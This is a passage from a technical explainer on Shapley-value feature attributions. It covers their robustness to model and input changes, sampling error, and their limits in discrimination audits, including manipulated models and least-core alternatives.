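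Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The classifier with a planted cue got a median rating of 4 from people who saw no explanation and 3 from those who saw maps from SmoothGrad, one of the gradient methods. People who saw the maps gave the normal classifier a median of 4. Both medians from people who saw the maps were the same with or without a warning about possible cues. The maps therefore raised some doubt about the faulty classifier, but 3 is only the midpoint of the scale. Participants rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2, only when they had both a warning and an explanation that scored the suspected concept by name.

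Even a heatmap that correctly highlights the cue a model relies on may not help its users. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from real cases. Their accuracy without AI was about 73%. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with a heatmap. Advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. The heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density, but the clinicians did no better with the heatmaps than without them.

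The watermark study by Clark and colleagues included Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. Watermarked pixels received about twice the average importance, however the networks had been trained. For Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 63% of the variation in this relative importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training or evenly spread over cats and dogs explained only 2%. When the researchers reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

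That is strong evidence against reading a bright patch on a map as proof of a shortcut, but some of the attributions may still be correct. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on photos with one, so the watermark did affect their output. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which removes the sign. If a network has learned the shortcut, adding the watermark should move its output towards "dog", while a network trained on evenly spread watermarks should not favour either class. Signed Shapley values might show that difference, but the study didn't test this.

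Some results are more favourable. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), three of the tested attribution methods helped people predict the decisions of a biased husky-or-wolf classifier, though no method helped them understand a classifier's failures on ImageNet. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective after all.

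Newer methods look for patterns across a dataset and rely less on people inspecting individual attribution maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions, and tests statistically whether the ranking differs between models. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups attribution maps to find several shortcuts in one model. Both still depend on informative attributions, and the watermark results make it doubtful that some attribution methods provide them.

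Researchers can also look for an unknown cue without any attribution, by removing the evidence that should matter. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) masked the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and tested whether networks could still classify them. Every network trained on PadChest, a large X-ray dataset, still did better than chance under every masking strategy. In game terms, this test measures the value of a coalition that should be worth nothing. The researcher needs to know where the real evidence is, but not what the cue is. However, the outline of a mask can itself carry information, for example about the size of the lungs.

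## Do supermodular interactions protect attributions against small changes?

Supermodularity does not generally protect a Shapley attribution against small changes, though it does guarantee that no group of features receives less than its own value. A slightly different model or input can move the attribution as far when features are complements as when they are substitutes. Supermodularity helps somewhat with sampling error, because an analyst who knows that a game is supermodular can work out how many samples are enough.

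### Changes to the value function

If a change to the model, the baseline or the data shifts every coalition's value by at most δ, then each marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) moves by at most 2δ, because it is the difference between two of these values. The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so it also moves by at most 2δ, whatever the signs of the interactions.

The limit is no lower for supermodular games. In any such game, we can add δ to the value of every coalition that contains feature i and subtract δ from the value of every other coalition. Each marginal contribution of i then rises by exactly 2δ, and so does its Shapley value. The changes cancel in the four-term formula for interactions, so every interaction stays the same and the new game is still supermodular.

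Small changes can easily destroy supermodularity. Each interaction combines four coalition values, so it can change by up to 4δ when each value shifts by up to δ. A game is therefore sure to stay supermodular only if all its interactions are at least 4δ. The game with shares of 5, 3 and 1 has two interactions of exactly zero, which an arbitrarily small change can make negative. Its Shapley value is more robust, because it gives every nonempty group smaller than the full set at least 1 more than that group is worth. If the empty coalition stays at zero, shifting the other values by up to 0.3 cannot push the Shapley value out of the core.

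*Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* (Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, 2012) calls the Shapley value "less robust" than the kernel, which in supermodular games is the same division as the nucleolus, because changing any one coalition's value changes every player's Shapley value but usually leaves the kernel unchanged. This comparison is about how often a division changes, not by how much. With ten features, raising the value of one five-feature coalition by 1 changes each Shapley value by only 1/1,260.

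### Changes to the input

For a model with Lipschitz constant L, the output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Let x and x′ be two inputs, and let b be a fixed baseline. To find v(S) for each of them, we keep the features in S and set the rest to b. The two masked inputs differ only in the features in S, so they are no farther apart than x and x′. Every coalition's value therefore changes by at most L × ‖x − x′‖. Using this as δ in the previous bound gives

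|φ_i(x) − φ_i(x′)| ≤ 2L × ‖x − x′‖.

Lin, Covert and Lee prove a more general version in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Marginal removal has the same bound as a fixed baseline, because averaging over baselines cannot increase the change. For conditional removal, L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output of the model and M limits how fast the distribution of the absent features changes with the kept ones. M can be large when features are strongly correlated. For two standardised normal features, their formula gives M = 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and M = 5.0 at 0.99. If the model outputs a probability, B = 1 and a correlation of 0.99 adds about 10 to L.

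Conditional removal protects attributions better when the model changes, because only differences on realistic inputs affect them. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) likewise show in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that marginal attributions can be unstable under model changes that are small on the data.

Lin, Covert and Lee find the same factor of 2 beyond the Shapley value, for every linear rule that keeps each feature's attribution between its smallest and largest marginal contributions. These rules include the Banzhaf value and the effect of removing one feature from the full input. For all d attributions together, they bound the Euclidean distance by 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖. This bound is looser than necessary because it adds up worst cases that cannot all occur together.

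The rules do differ when we measure the total squared change in the coalition values instead of the largest single change. With ten features, changes whose squares sum to 1 can move the list of attributions by at most 0.45 for the Shapley value, 0.06 for the Banzhaf value and 3.3 for single-feature removal. The Shapley value has the lowest possible maximum among rules that satisfy efficiency and keep attributions within the range of marginal contributions. But robustness alone is a poor reason to choose a rule, because a rule that gives every feature zero is perfectly robust.

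Lin, Covert and Lee also trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. On wine-quality data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, more weight decay made the Shapley attributions change less when they perturbed the input, under every removal method they tried. This supports the idea that the robustness of attributions depends on the robustness of the model, although the researchers call their bounds overly conservative in many cases. L is a worst case over all inputs and is hard to compute for a realistic network. The bound also doesn't cover boosted trees, whose outputs jump and so have no finite L.

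### Interactions in attacked images

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a classifier fail. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how such perturbations affect interactions between pairs of image regions. They averaged each pair's interaction over contexts with m other regions present, and called m the order of the interaction. A high-order interaction therefore still involves only two regions, but is measured with most of the image present.

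They attacked several networks trained on ImageNet and explained the log-probability of the correct class. In ResNet-18, the attack lowered the average interaction from 0.01 to −0.059 with 95% of the regions present, but only slightly with fewer than half present. In networks trained on attacked images, a standard defence, low- and middle-order interactions accounted for more of the attack's effect.

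The negative average means that at least some attacked images did not give supermodular games. The small positive average before the attack doesn't show that the original games were supermodular, since many of their interactions could easily have been negative. The attack changed the interactions, but nothing in the experiment suggests that positive ones had been protecting the classifier.

High-order interactions also have little weight in a Shapley value. Interactions of order m have a total weight proportional to n − 1 − m, so those with 95% of the regions present count about one-twentieth as much as those with no other region present. But the attack still changes the attributions, because they must sum to the model's score minus its baseline score. Ren and colleagues chose perturbations that lowered the correct class's raw score by about 8. If we explain that score with a fixed baseline,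 the Shapley values must also fall by about 8 in total, whatever the interactions are.

To test their account, Ren and colleagues replaced random pixels in attacked images with the average of their surroundings. Replacing 30% of the pixels restored the correct label for 44% of the images that had fooled ResNet-18. They attribute this to the loss of high-order interactions. However, replacing pixels also removes part of the perturbation, so the result doesn't establish that interactions are the cause.

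These attacks targeted the prediction, but an attacker may instead try to change the explanation without changing the prediction. Lin, Covert and Lee cite earlier work that did this to gradient-based attributions of images. A shift in high-order interactions is therefore only indirect evidence about how easily someone could manipulate a Shapley attribution.

### How many random orders are enough?

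With more than a few dozen features, analysts usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. The simplest method draws random orders and averages each feature's marginal contributions over them. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, use Hoeffding's inequality to find a sufficient number of orders. If a feature's marginal contributions lie in a range of width r, then the estimate is within t of the true value with probability at least 1 − α when the number of orders is at least

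r² × ln(2/α) / (2t²).

In a supermodular game, a feature's range r is its contribution when it arrives last minus its contribution when it arrives first. For feature 1 in the 5-3-1 game, r = 9 − 2 = 7. For an error of at most 0.5 with 95% confidence, the formula gives 49 × ln(40) / 0.5 = 361.5, so 362 random orders are enough. For feature 3, which has a range of 3, 67 orders are enough.

A game with only six orders doesn't need sampling, but larger games do, and the number of features doesn't appear in the formula for how many orders to sample. If a feature in a game with 300 players had a range of 7, 362 orders would still be enough for it. Each order does take more model runs as the game grows, about one per feature. Only two of those runs concern any given feature, as *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) notes.

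The figure of 362 orders is conservative. Feature 1's contributions have a variance of 10, so the usual normal approximation gives about 154. Maleki and colleagues object to that approximation because it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. When the variance is known, they use Chebyshev's inequality instead, which requires 800 orders.

Supermodularity helps here because the analyst can find the range, r, from a few model runs. Without it, the analyst needs another bound on r. For a model that outputs a probability, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r is at most 2 whatever the interactions are. An error of 0.05 at 95% confidence then requires 2,952 orders. If the game is supermodular and the first and last contributions differ by only 0.3, 67 orders are enough.

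A submodular game is as convenient as a supermodular one, because a feature contributes most when it joins first and least when it joins last. A supermodular game becomes submodular if we measure what the full set loses when a group leaves, as in the second variance game. The sampling error stays the same, because each feature's contribution in any order equals its contribution in the reverse order of the original game.

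Superadditivity does not guarantee this range, although Maleki's 2015 doctoral thesis states it for all superadditive games. The three-feature majority model is a counterexample. Each feature contributes zero when added first or last, so the range would be zero and no sampling would be needed, but its Shapley value is 1/3.

### Relative error

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the absolute error, which may be large compared with a small attribution. Liben-Nowell and colleagues instead bound the relative error for games that are both supermodular and monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the value. With n features, 4n(n − 1)/ε² random orders are enough to estimate every Shapley value to within a fraction ε of its true value, with probability at least 3/4. For 20 features and a relative error of 10%, that is 152,000 orders.

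A feature makes its largest contribution when it arrives last, which happens in one in every n orders. No contribution is negative, so the largest is at most nφ_i; otherwise the average would exceed φ_i. Liben-Nowell and colleagues conclude that the variance is at most (n − 1)φ_i² and apply Chebyshev's inequality.

They later added a note that a step in their proof was wrong, but their sample size is correct because the original variance bound holds. Maleki had disputed the bound, arguing that a variable has its largest variance when it takes its two extreme values equally often. That is true when only the range is fixed, but here the mean is also fixed, at φ_i. A contribution X between 0 and nφ_i satisfies X² ≤ nφ_i X, so its mean square is at most nφ_i². Subtracting φ_i² gives the original bound.

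Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary. If either fails, no algorithm that checks only polynomially many coalitions can always tell whether a Shapley value is zero, because one unchecked coalition among exponentially many can determine the answer. The resulting Shapley value may be tiny, so mistaking it for zero would cause a large relative error but very little absolute error.

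Some features lower the score, so a supermodular game from a real model may well not be monotone. Subtracting each feature's standalone value from the value of every coalition that contains it makes any supermodular game monotone. The sample then gives an estimate of how much each feature receives beyond its standalone value.

### Why repeated SHAP runs disagree

Most analysts run a program with a fixed budget of coalitions instead of calculating a sample size, and the result can depend on the random seed. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP 20 times on the same input from a dataset of dried beans, with a budget of 200 coalitions and four features in each explanation. Only 74% of the features that appeared in at least one explanation appeared in all 20. Kelodjou and colleagues call agreement between runs "stability", a third meaning of the word.

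Kelodjou and colleagues trace the disagreement to how KernelSHAP chooses coalitions. With 15 features and 1,200 coalitions, it includes all 240 coalitions that have only one or two features present or only one or two absent, then draws the other 960 at random from the rest. Their method instead includes every coalition of one size before moving to the next, and samples only within the last size it reaches. If the allowed number of coalitions exactly completes that size, there is no sampling and every run gives the same answer. They report that this does not make the explanations less faithful to the model. However, a method with no randomness can repeat the same error on every run, so agreement between runs does not prove accuracy.

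*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares KernelSHAP with a method based on random orders, using five seeds, four datasets and five types of model. Both methods show similar patterns of disagreement, but coalition sampling may not explain all of it, because the seed also affects the choice of background data, which stand in for the absent features. The 362-order calculation assumes exact coalition values. If a small background sample makes each value wrong by up to δ, the attribution can be wrong by a further 2δ, and drawing more orders will not remove that error.

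Recent estimators reduce the variance in several ways:

- *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) never draws the same coalition twice, so the sampling error disappears once every coalition is in the sample. It also estimates the error that remains before then.
- *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression and gets more accurate estimates than KernelSHAP or random orders.
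- Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-Shapley*, update the estimate in small batches and report savings of up to 85% in computing time. Their theorem that this also cuts the variance by a fixed factor looks wrong. As the penalty term in their method shrinks towards zero, each update becomes an ordinary KernelSHAP estimate from the latest batch, with no reduction in variance.

A simpler improvement is to pair every random order with its reverse. For any two features i and j, j comes before i in exactly one of the two orders, so averaging i's contributions over both gives i half of the pair's dividend. One order and its reverse therefore give the exact Shapley values in any game with dividends only for single features and pairs, such as the phone-price game, whatever the signs of the interactions. In the 5-3-1 game, which has a three-way dividend, pairing cuts the variance of feature 1's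 estimate by 90% for the same number of orders.

### Stable but fragile, robust but unstable

Two models with a baseline of zeros show how far coalitional stability and robustness can come apart:

| Model | Shapley values at (1, 1) | In the core at (1, 1)? | Shapley values at (0.999, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.999) | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | 0, 0 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0.5, 0.5 | No | 0.4995, 0.5005 |

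The first model needs both features, so its game is supermodular and the attribution is in the core. But the model is so steep that lowering x₁ by 0.001 reduces every attribution to zero. The second model is the earlier max example, whose core is empty, yet the same change moves each feature's attribution by only 0.0005.

At (1, 1), sampling error is the same for both models, because each feature contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other. Sampling more orders would make either estimate more precise, but it would not make the first model less steep or give the second a non-empty core.

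## Can attributions be trusted in an audit for discrimination?

Two models can give every real person the same score and still receive different attributions. Suppose that two features are always equal in the data, X₁ = X₂, and take the values 1 and −1 equally often, so their mean is 0. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then agree on everyone, and so do max(x₁, x₂) and min(x₁, x₂). At the input (1, 1) they all output 1, but the attributions are:

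| Model | Marginal removal | In the core? | Conditional removal | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 | No |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 | No |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 | No |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0.5, 0.5 | No | 0.5, 0.5 | No |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 | No |

Under marginal removal, the three linear models have additive games, so their attributions are in the core. But we can't distinguish these models using the data, so we can't use it to decide whether X₁ should get 1, 0.5 or 0. Under conditional removal, either feature alone determines the output. Each feature is worth 1 alone and the pair is also worth 1, so the core is empty.

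For the linear models, marginal removal gives a stable attribution that the data do not determine. Under conditional removal the data do determine the attribution, but it is no longer stable. Marginal removal does not guarantee stability in general. It evaluates the model on inputs that pair a 1 with a −1, which never occur in the data, and the outputs on these inputs make the features substitutes under max and complements under min.

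Suppose X₁ is an applicant's sex, coded as 1 for men. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts discrimination based on it. X₂ is then a perfect proxy for sex. All five models score men 2 points higher than women, but the marginal attribution to a man's sex is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on which formula the lender fitted.

### Models that almost agree

Real proxies are rarely perfect, but the problem survives when features are only correlated. Miroshnikov and colleagues compare two models f and g by the typical difference between their scores on the data. For the conditional Shapley value they prove that

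the sum over i of E[(φ_i(f) − φ_i(g))²] ≤ E[(f(X) − g(X))²].

If two models' scores typically differ by 0.01, their whole lists of conditional attributions typically differ by no more than 0.01. Models that behave similarly on real data therefore have similar conditional attributions.

Marginal attributions have no such guarantee when features are dependent. If swapping feature values between people creates combinations that never occur, two models can agree on all the data but have different attributions, as in the duplicated-feature example. Miroshnikov and colleagues call this problem ill-posed because the model's behaviour on the data does not determine unique attributions.

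Even if every combination can occur, the attributions may change by an arbitrarily large multiple of the change in the scores. This happens if, for some pair of features i and j, the quantity

[P(X_i in A) × P(X_j in B) / P(X_i in A and X_j in B)] × [P(X_i in A) + P(X_j in B)]

has no upper limit as A and B range over sets of values that have some chance of occurring together. In words, some combinations must be far rarer than they would be if the features were independent, and the separate values must not be so rare that this hardly matters.

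For example, suppose two models' scores are equal except when X_i is in A and X_j is in B, where they differ by 1. If few people meet both conditions, the models agree on almost all of the data. But marginal removal replaces the X_j values of people in A with those of other people, so the combination appears far more often than it does in the data, and everyone in A has different attributions under the two models.

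The condition is easy to meet, since any two jointly normal features with nonzero correlation meet it. Let A be the values of X_i within one standard deviation of its mean, which cover 68% of people, and let B be the values of X_j above some cut-off. As the cut-off rises, the people in B also have more extreme values of X_i, so the proportion of them in A falls towards zero and the ratio grows without limit.

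That is a worst case over all possible models, some of them very odd, but ordinary linear models can also show the effect. In an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ are the same quantity measured with a little noise, so the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ give nearly identical scores. Switching from the first model to the second doubles the marginal attribution of X₁ and reduces that of X₂ to zero, while the conditional attributions barely change.

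Their remedy is to treat strongly dependent features as one player. If the groups are independent of each other, marginal and conditional removal give the same game, so the attributions vary continuously with the model's outputs on the data. In the duplicated-feature example, the pair's attribution is 1 for every model. An auditor can therefore get a reliable attribution for a group containing sex and its proxies, but can't tell from it whether the lender uses sex itself.

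### Should an unused attribute receive credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal removal is the right definition and not just a convenient approximation. They reason that the numbers fed into a model cause its output, regardless of how the underlying traits are related in the world. To find the effect of some inputs, we therefore set them to given values and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which is what marginal removal does.

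Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly accuse a model of discrimination because conditional removal gives credit to features the model doesn't use. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. Conditional removal gave nonzero attributions to the other seven, including sex. They also say that a tiny amount of noise in the data would make all ten attributions identical, because the value of any one feature would then identify the patient.

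Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal removal a "catch-22", because conditional removal can reveal proxies but its results depend on which features count as players, while marginal removal tests the model on unrealistic inputs. In the duplicated-feature example, conditional removal attributes 0.5 to a man's sex if the audit includes the copy and 1 if it does not.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to use causal knowledge to choose the order in which features arrive. If sex causes the proxy, sex always arrives first and gets the full attribution of 1. This suits an auditor looking for the source of a disparity, but the attributions then depend on the causal relationships assumed.

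Much of this dispute disappears once we separate whether the model responds to an attribute from whether its scores differ between groups. Janzing and colleagues are right about the first question. The second can be answered from the conditional game before any Shapley averaging. The value of sex alone, minus the value of the empty coalition, is the average score for the applicant's sex minus the average for everyone. In the example this is 1 for men and −1 for women, which gives the full gap of 2. Shapley averaging then splits each figure equally between sex and the proxy, so the attribution to sex is only half as large. An auditor who wants the gap should therefore report the value of sex alone, which can be calculated from just scores and group labels.

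### What a near-zero attribution shows

Under marginal removal, a protected attribute gets an attribution near zero if the model hardly responds to it or if its positive and negative contributions cancel, and outcomes can be unequal in either case. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves that a zero attribution for everyone establishes equal outcomes if the model is linear and the features are independent. The features are not independent when some of them are proxies for the protected attribute, because proxies are correlated with it.

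They also give an example in which both removal methods fail. Let x₁ be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the protected attribute be the square of x₁, which is 1 or 4, and let the model output x₁. The attribute gets an attribution of zero under marginal removal because the model ignores it, and zero under conditional removal because the average score is zero in both groups. But the scores are −1 and 1 in group 1 and −2 and 2 in group 4. If a lender approves scores above 1.5, it approves nobody in group 1 and half of group 4.

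*FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool for finding unfairness in neural networks and reports results on Adult, a real census dataset used to predict income. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio of favourable prediction rates between racial groups was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. The paper attributes this to proxies for race, which is plausible, but the ratio alone does not show which features are responsible or whether there is a good reason to use them. The tool also trains its own network, so the result may not hold for the model a company uses.

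The size of an attribution also depends on how common each group is. Suppose a model deducts 10 points from every woman's score. If half the applicants are women, marginal removal gives a woman's sex an attribution of −5 and a man's +5. If 90% are women, the attributions are −1 and +9, so the penalty looks small for women even though each still loses 10 points. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) instead uses the group with the higher success rate as the baseline, which gives −10 and 0 whatever the proportions. That baseline is better for this purpose, but one of the paper's arguments for it is doubtful. The paper warns that with an average baseline, a decision that uses no protected information could still look biased, but if a score doesn't depend on an attribute, replacing the attribute's value with any baseline leaves the score unchanged.

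Large attributions don't prove unequal outcomes either. If sex and a near-perfect proxy enter a model as 10(x₁ − x₂), their attributions can each be about 10 points in size but nearly cancel, so the score hardly changes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, also warns that SHAP can divide credit between protected attributes and proxies in ways that are technically correct but misleading about the source of discrimination.

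### Equal outcomes and equal treatment

Mougan and colleagues suggest looking at the attributions of all the other features, and say a model treats groups equally if the full list of attributions has the same distribution in each group. Equal treatment implies equal outcomes, because each score is the sum of its attributions plus a constant. But outcomes can be equal without equal treatment if differences in the attributions cancel. In their example the model is x₁ + x₂. In one group x₁ averages 2 and x₂ averages −2, and in the other group the two features swap roles. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, but under marginal removal the attribution of x₁ averages 2 in the first group and −2 in the second.

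The Equal Treatment Inspector tests for such differences. It is a second classifier, trained to predict a person's group from the attributions of the unprotected features. Its score is how often, on new data, it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If the attributions are independent of the group, the expected score is 50%. If a lender uses a perfect proxy for sex, the inspector would score 100%, even though sex itself has an attribution of zero.

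This is a more sensible use of attributions than reading one bar of a chart, but "equal treatment" is a strong name for it. The model x₁ + x₂ applies the same formula to everyone, yet if one group has more income and the other more savings, the inspector will detect that their scores come from different sources. That difference is not obviously unfair, so a positive result is a reason to examine the features responsible but does not by itself establish discrimination.

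### The trained model or the training procedure?

*The Attribution Impossibility* applies its result about correlated features to audits. Suppose a proxy for a protected attribute and an ordinary feature are strongly correlated and about equally important. Retraining the model with another random seed then ranks the proxy above the other feature about half the time, so auditors who examine two separately trained models reach opposite conclusions with probability 1/2.

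The paper's remedy is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when features cannot be separated. In the duplicated-feature example, if half the models learn x₁ and half learn x₂, averaging their marginal attributions gives 0.5 for each feature, the same as conditional removal.

The theorem is correct, but the paper overstates its consequence when it says that such an audit depends on the seed and "not on the model's actual reliance" on the attribute. If one trained model relies on postcode and another on income, an audit that reports this difference describes both accurately. An applicant rejected by the postcode model needs an explanation of that model. The average over 25 models is more relevant to a regulator who wants to know what a lender's training procedure tends to produce.

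It is less clear how different two features must be to avoid the problem. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the ranking flips 48% of the time in one of the paper's experiments, but never in a closer look at the same settings.

Auditors who cannot query a company's system often train a mimic, a model that reproduces the system's known decisions, and explain that instead. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup. The Markup's mimic and a second mimic, which used the same type of model with default settings, were both 69% accurate, but SHAP identified different features as important in each. A company could dispute any such finding by pointing to another equally accurate mimic.

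### Defences against misleading models

A developer can also deliberately build a discriminatory model so that its attributions look harmless. Researchers have tested several defences, with some success.

Rawal and colleagues propose explanations that use only decisions the system has already made. They fit a sum of single-feature functions to those decisions, randomly leaving out features during fitting so that the sum gives a reasonable prediction from whatever features are available. They count a feature as important if knowing its value should change our prediction of the decision a lot. In ten experiments, they tested this on recidivism models that concealed their use of race and loan models that concealed their use of gender. Their method ranked the sensitive feature first in every explanation in six experiments, and in more than 89% of explanations in each of the other four. SHAP and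 LIME ranked it first in at most 5% of explanations, with one exception, where they still ranked an irrelevant feature first more often.

That is a large improvement, but the models in these tests were designed to mislead SHAP and LIME, not the new method. The method also measures what predicts a decision, not what the model uses, so it would give two duplicated features the same importance whichever one the model relied on. The fitted sum is also a simple mimic, although Rawal and colleagues say that the method needs none. The method's main practical advantage is that it works without new queries. Rawal and colleagues interpret the EU AI Act as letting regulators see a system's outputs on existing data, but not always letting them test it on new inputs.

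In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the product was more robust to attempts to hide discrimination than either score alone. They acknowledge not testing it against models designed to mislead the combination, so the real gain could be much smaller.

Another approach is to check explanations after producing them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests AXE, a metric of explanation quality. AXE always scored the correct explanation above misleading ones, while an established metric sometimes scored a misleading one higher. However, the models in these tests based their decisions on the protected feature alone, so comparing decisions between groups would have exposed them without any explanation. A harder and more realistic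 test would use models in which the protected feature has a modest influence among many legitimate features.

If a company explains its decisions with a simplified model, an auditor can check whether that model reproduces the real decisions equally well for each group. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences between groups can be a warning sign, but any imperfect simplification will produce some difference, and no test can eliminate misleading explanations in general. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies how an auditor's prior knowledge can help, and describes robustness to advanced manipulation as an open problem.

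### Measuring outcomes directly

An audit is safest when it starts from the decisions people actually received. An auditor with complete records and group labels can compare approval rates without removing any features. These rates do not depend on a baseline or on which features count as players, and a misleading attribution cannot change them. The comparison should use the lender's real cut-off, because groups with equal average scores can have very different approval rates, as in the example with the squared feature.

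Any gap an audit finds between groups needs a margin of error. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises audits that compare a single number with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb from US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants regardless of group. In a group of 20, the observed rate will fall below the 40% cutoff about 13% of the time by chance, raising a false alarm. Conversely, rates of 50% and 42.5% pass the rule, but with 10,000 people in each group the difference is almost certainly real. Ferrara recommends hypothesis tests that adapt to group size, with Bayesian methods for small groups.

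A real gap may still have a legitimate explanation, such as a difference in relevant qualifications. Ferrara therefore also tests whether a ranking depends on the protected attribute after accounting for features relevant to the task. This comes closer to what many people mean by discrimination, but someone has to decide which features are relevant. If the auditor adjusts for a proxy that the lender should not have used, the adjustment can remove the disparity the audit is meant to detect.

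An auditor with query access can test whether the model uses the attribute directly by changing only that attribute for each applicant and recording how the decision changes. Recording each applicant's change separately prevents increases and decreases from cancelling, as they can in a Shapley value. This test misses proxies, so it can't replace the comparison of outcomes.

All the group comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group, and lenders often lack that information. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that inferring race from other data not only adds noise but also turns the estimated disparities into mixtures of the effects for different groups. Suppose that two groups of equal size have approval rates of 60% and 40%, and the inferred labels are right 80% of the time, independently of the decisions. The measured rates are then 56% and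 44%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. In practice the errors often depend on where people live and how much they earn, which also affect lending decisions, so the distortion is harder to correct.

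## Which other attribution rules cope with negative interactions?

When negative interactions leave the core empty, no attribution that adds up to the output is stable, so the alternatives to the Shapley value give up different properties. The least core and the nucleolus still add up to the output and minimize the largest shortfall, but they are not linear. API and several other rules do not require attributions to add up to the output. Interaction indices report joint effects separately instead of dividing them among the features.

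### The least core as a linear program

The least core comes from a linear program that chooses the shares x and the shortfall ε together:

minimise ε, subject to

x(N) = v(N), and

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S except the empty and full sets.

Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant on income, a deposit and a guarantor, and that removing features gives these values:

| Features present | Score |
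|---|---|
| Income | 6 |
| Deposit | 3 |
| Guarantor | 1 |
| Income and deposit | 8 |
| Income and guarantor | 7 |
| Deposit and guarantor | 8 |
| All three | 10 |

The deposit and the guarantor are complements, because their separate values add up to only 4 but together they are worth 8. Income overlaps with the pair, because income alone is worth 6 and the pair is worth 8, but all three together are worth only 10.

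Income must receive at least 6 − ε, and the other two features at least 8 − ε between them. These add up to at least 14 − 2ε, and there are only 10 points to divide, so ε is at least 2. At ε = 2, income gets exactly 4 and the other two get 6 between them. The remaining constraints only require the deposit to get between 2 and 5, so ε* = 2 and the core is empty. The Shapley values are 4.5, 3.5 and 2, which leave the deposit and the guarantor 2.5 short of 8 together.

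Here, two groups that together contain each feature once were enough to prove that ε* is at least 2. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses the general version of this argument. Some coalitions get positive weights that add up to 1, chosen so that, for every feature, the coalitions containing it have the same total weight μ. The weighted average of the coalitions' values, minus μ × v(N), is then a lower bound on ε*, and the best choice of weights gives ε* exactly. In the three-feature majority model, a weight of 1/3 on each pair gives the bound 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

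Like API scores, least-core attributions for the trees of a forest can't be added up to explain the whole forest. Yan and Procaccia doubt that this matters, because one can define a single game for the whole forest. They also point out that the loss from adding them up is limited. If one tree's division leaves no group more than 0.1 short and another's leaves none more than 0.2 short, the sum of the divisions leaves no group more than 0.3 short.

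### Choosing one division from many

In the lender's game, one least-core division gives the deposit 2 and the guarantor 4, while another gives the deposit 5 and the guarantor 1. Both solve the program equally well, and a standard solver may return whichever corner of the solution set it reaches first. A user therefore needs a second rule, called a selector, to pick one division.

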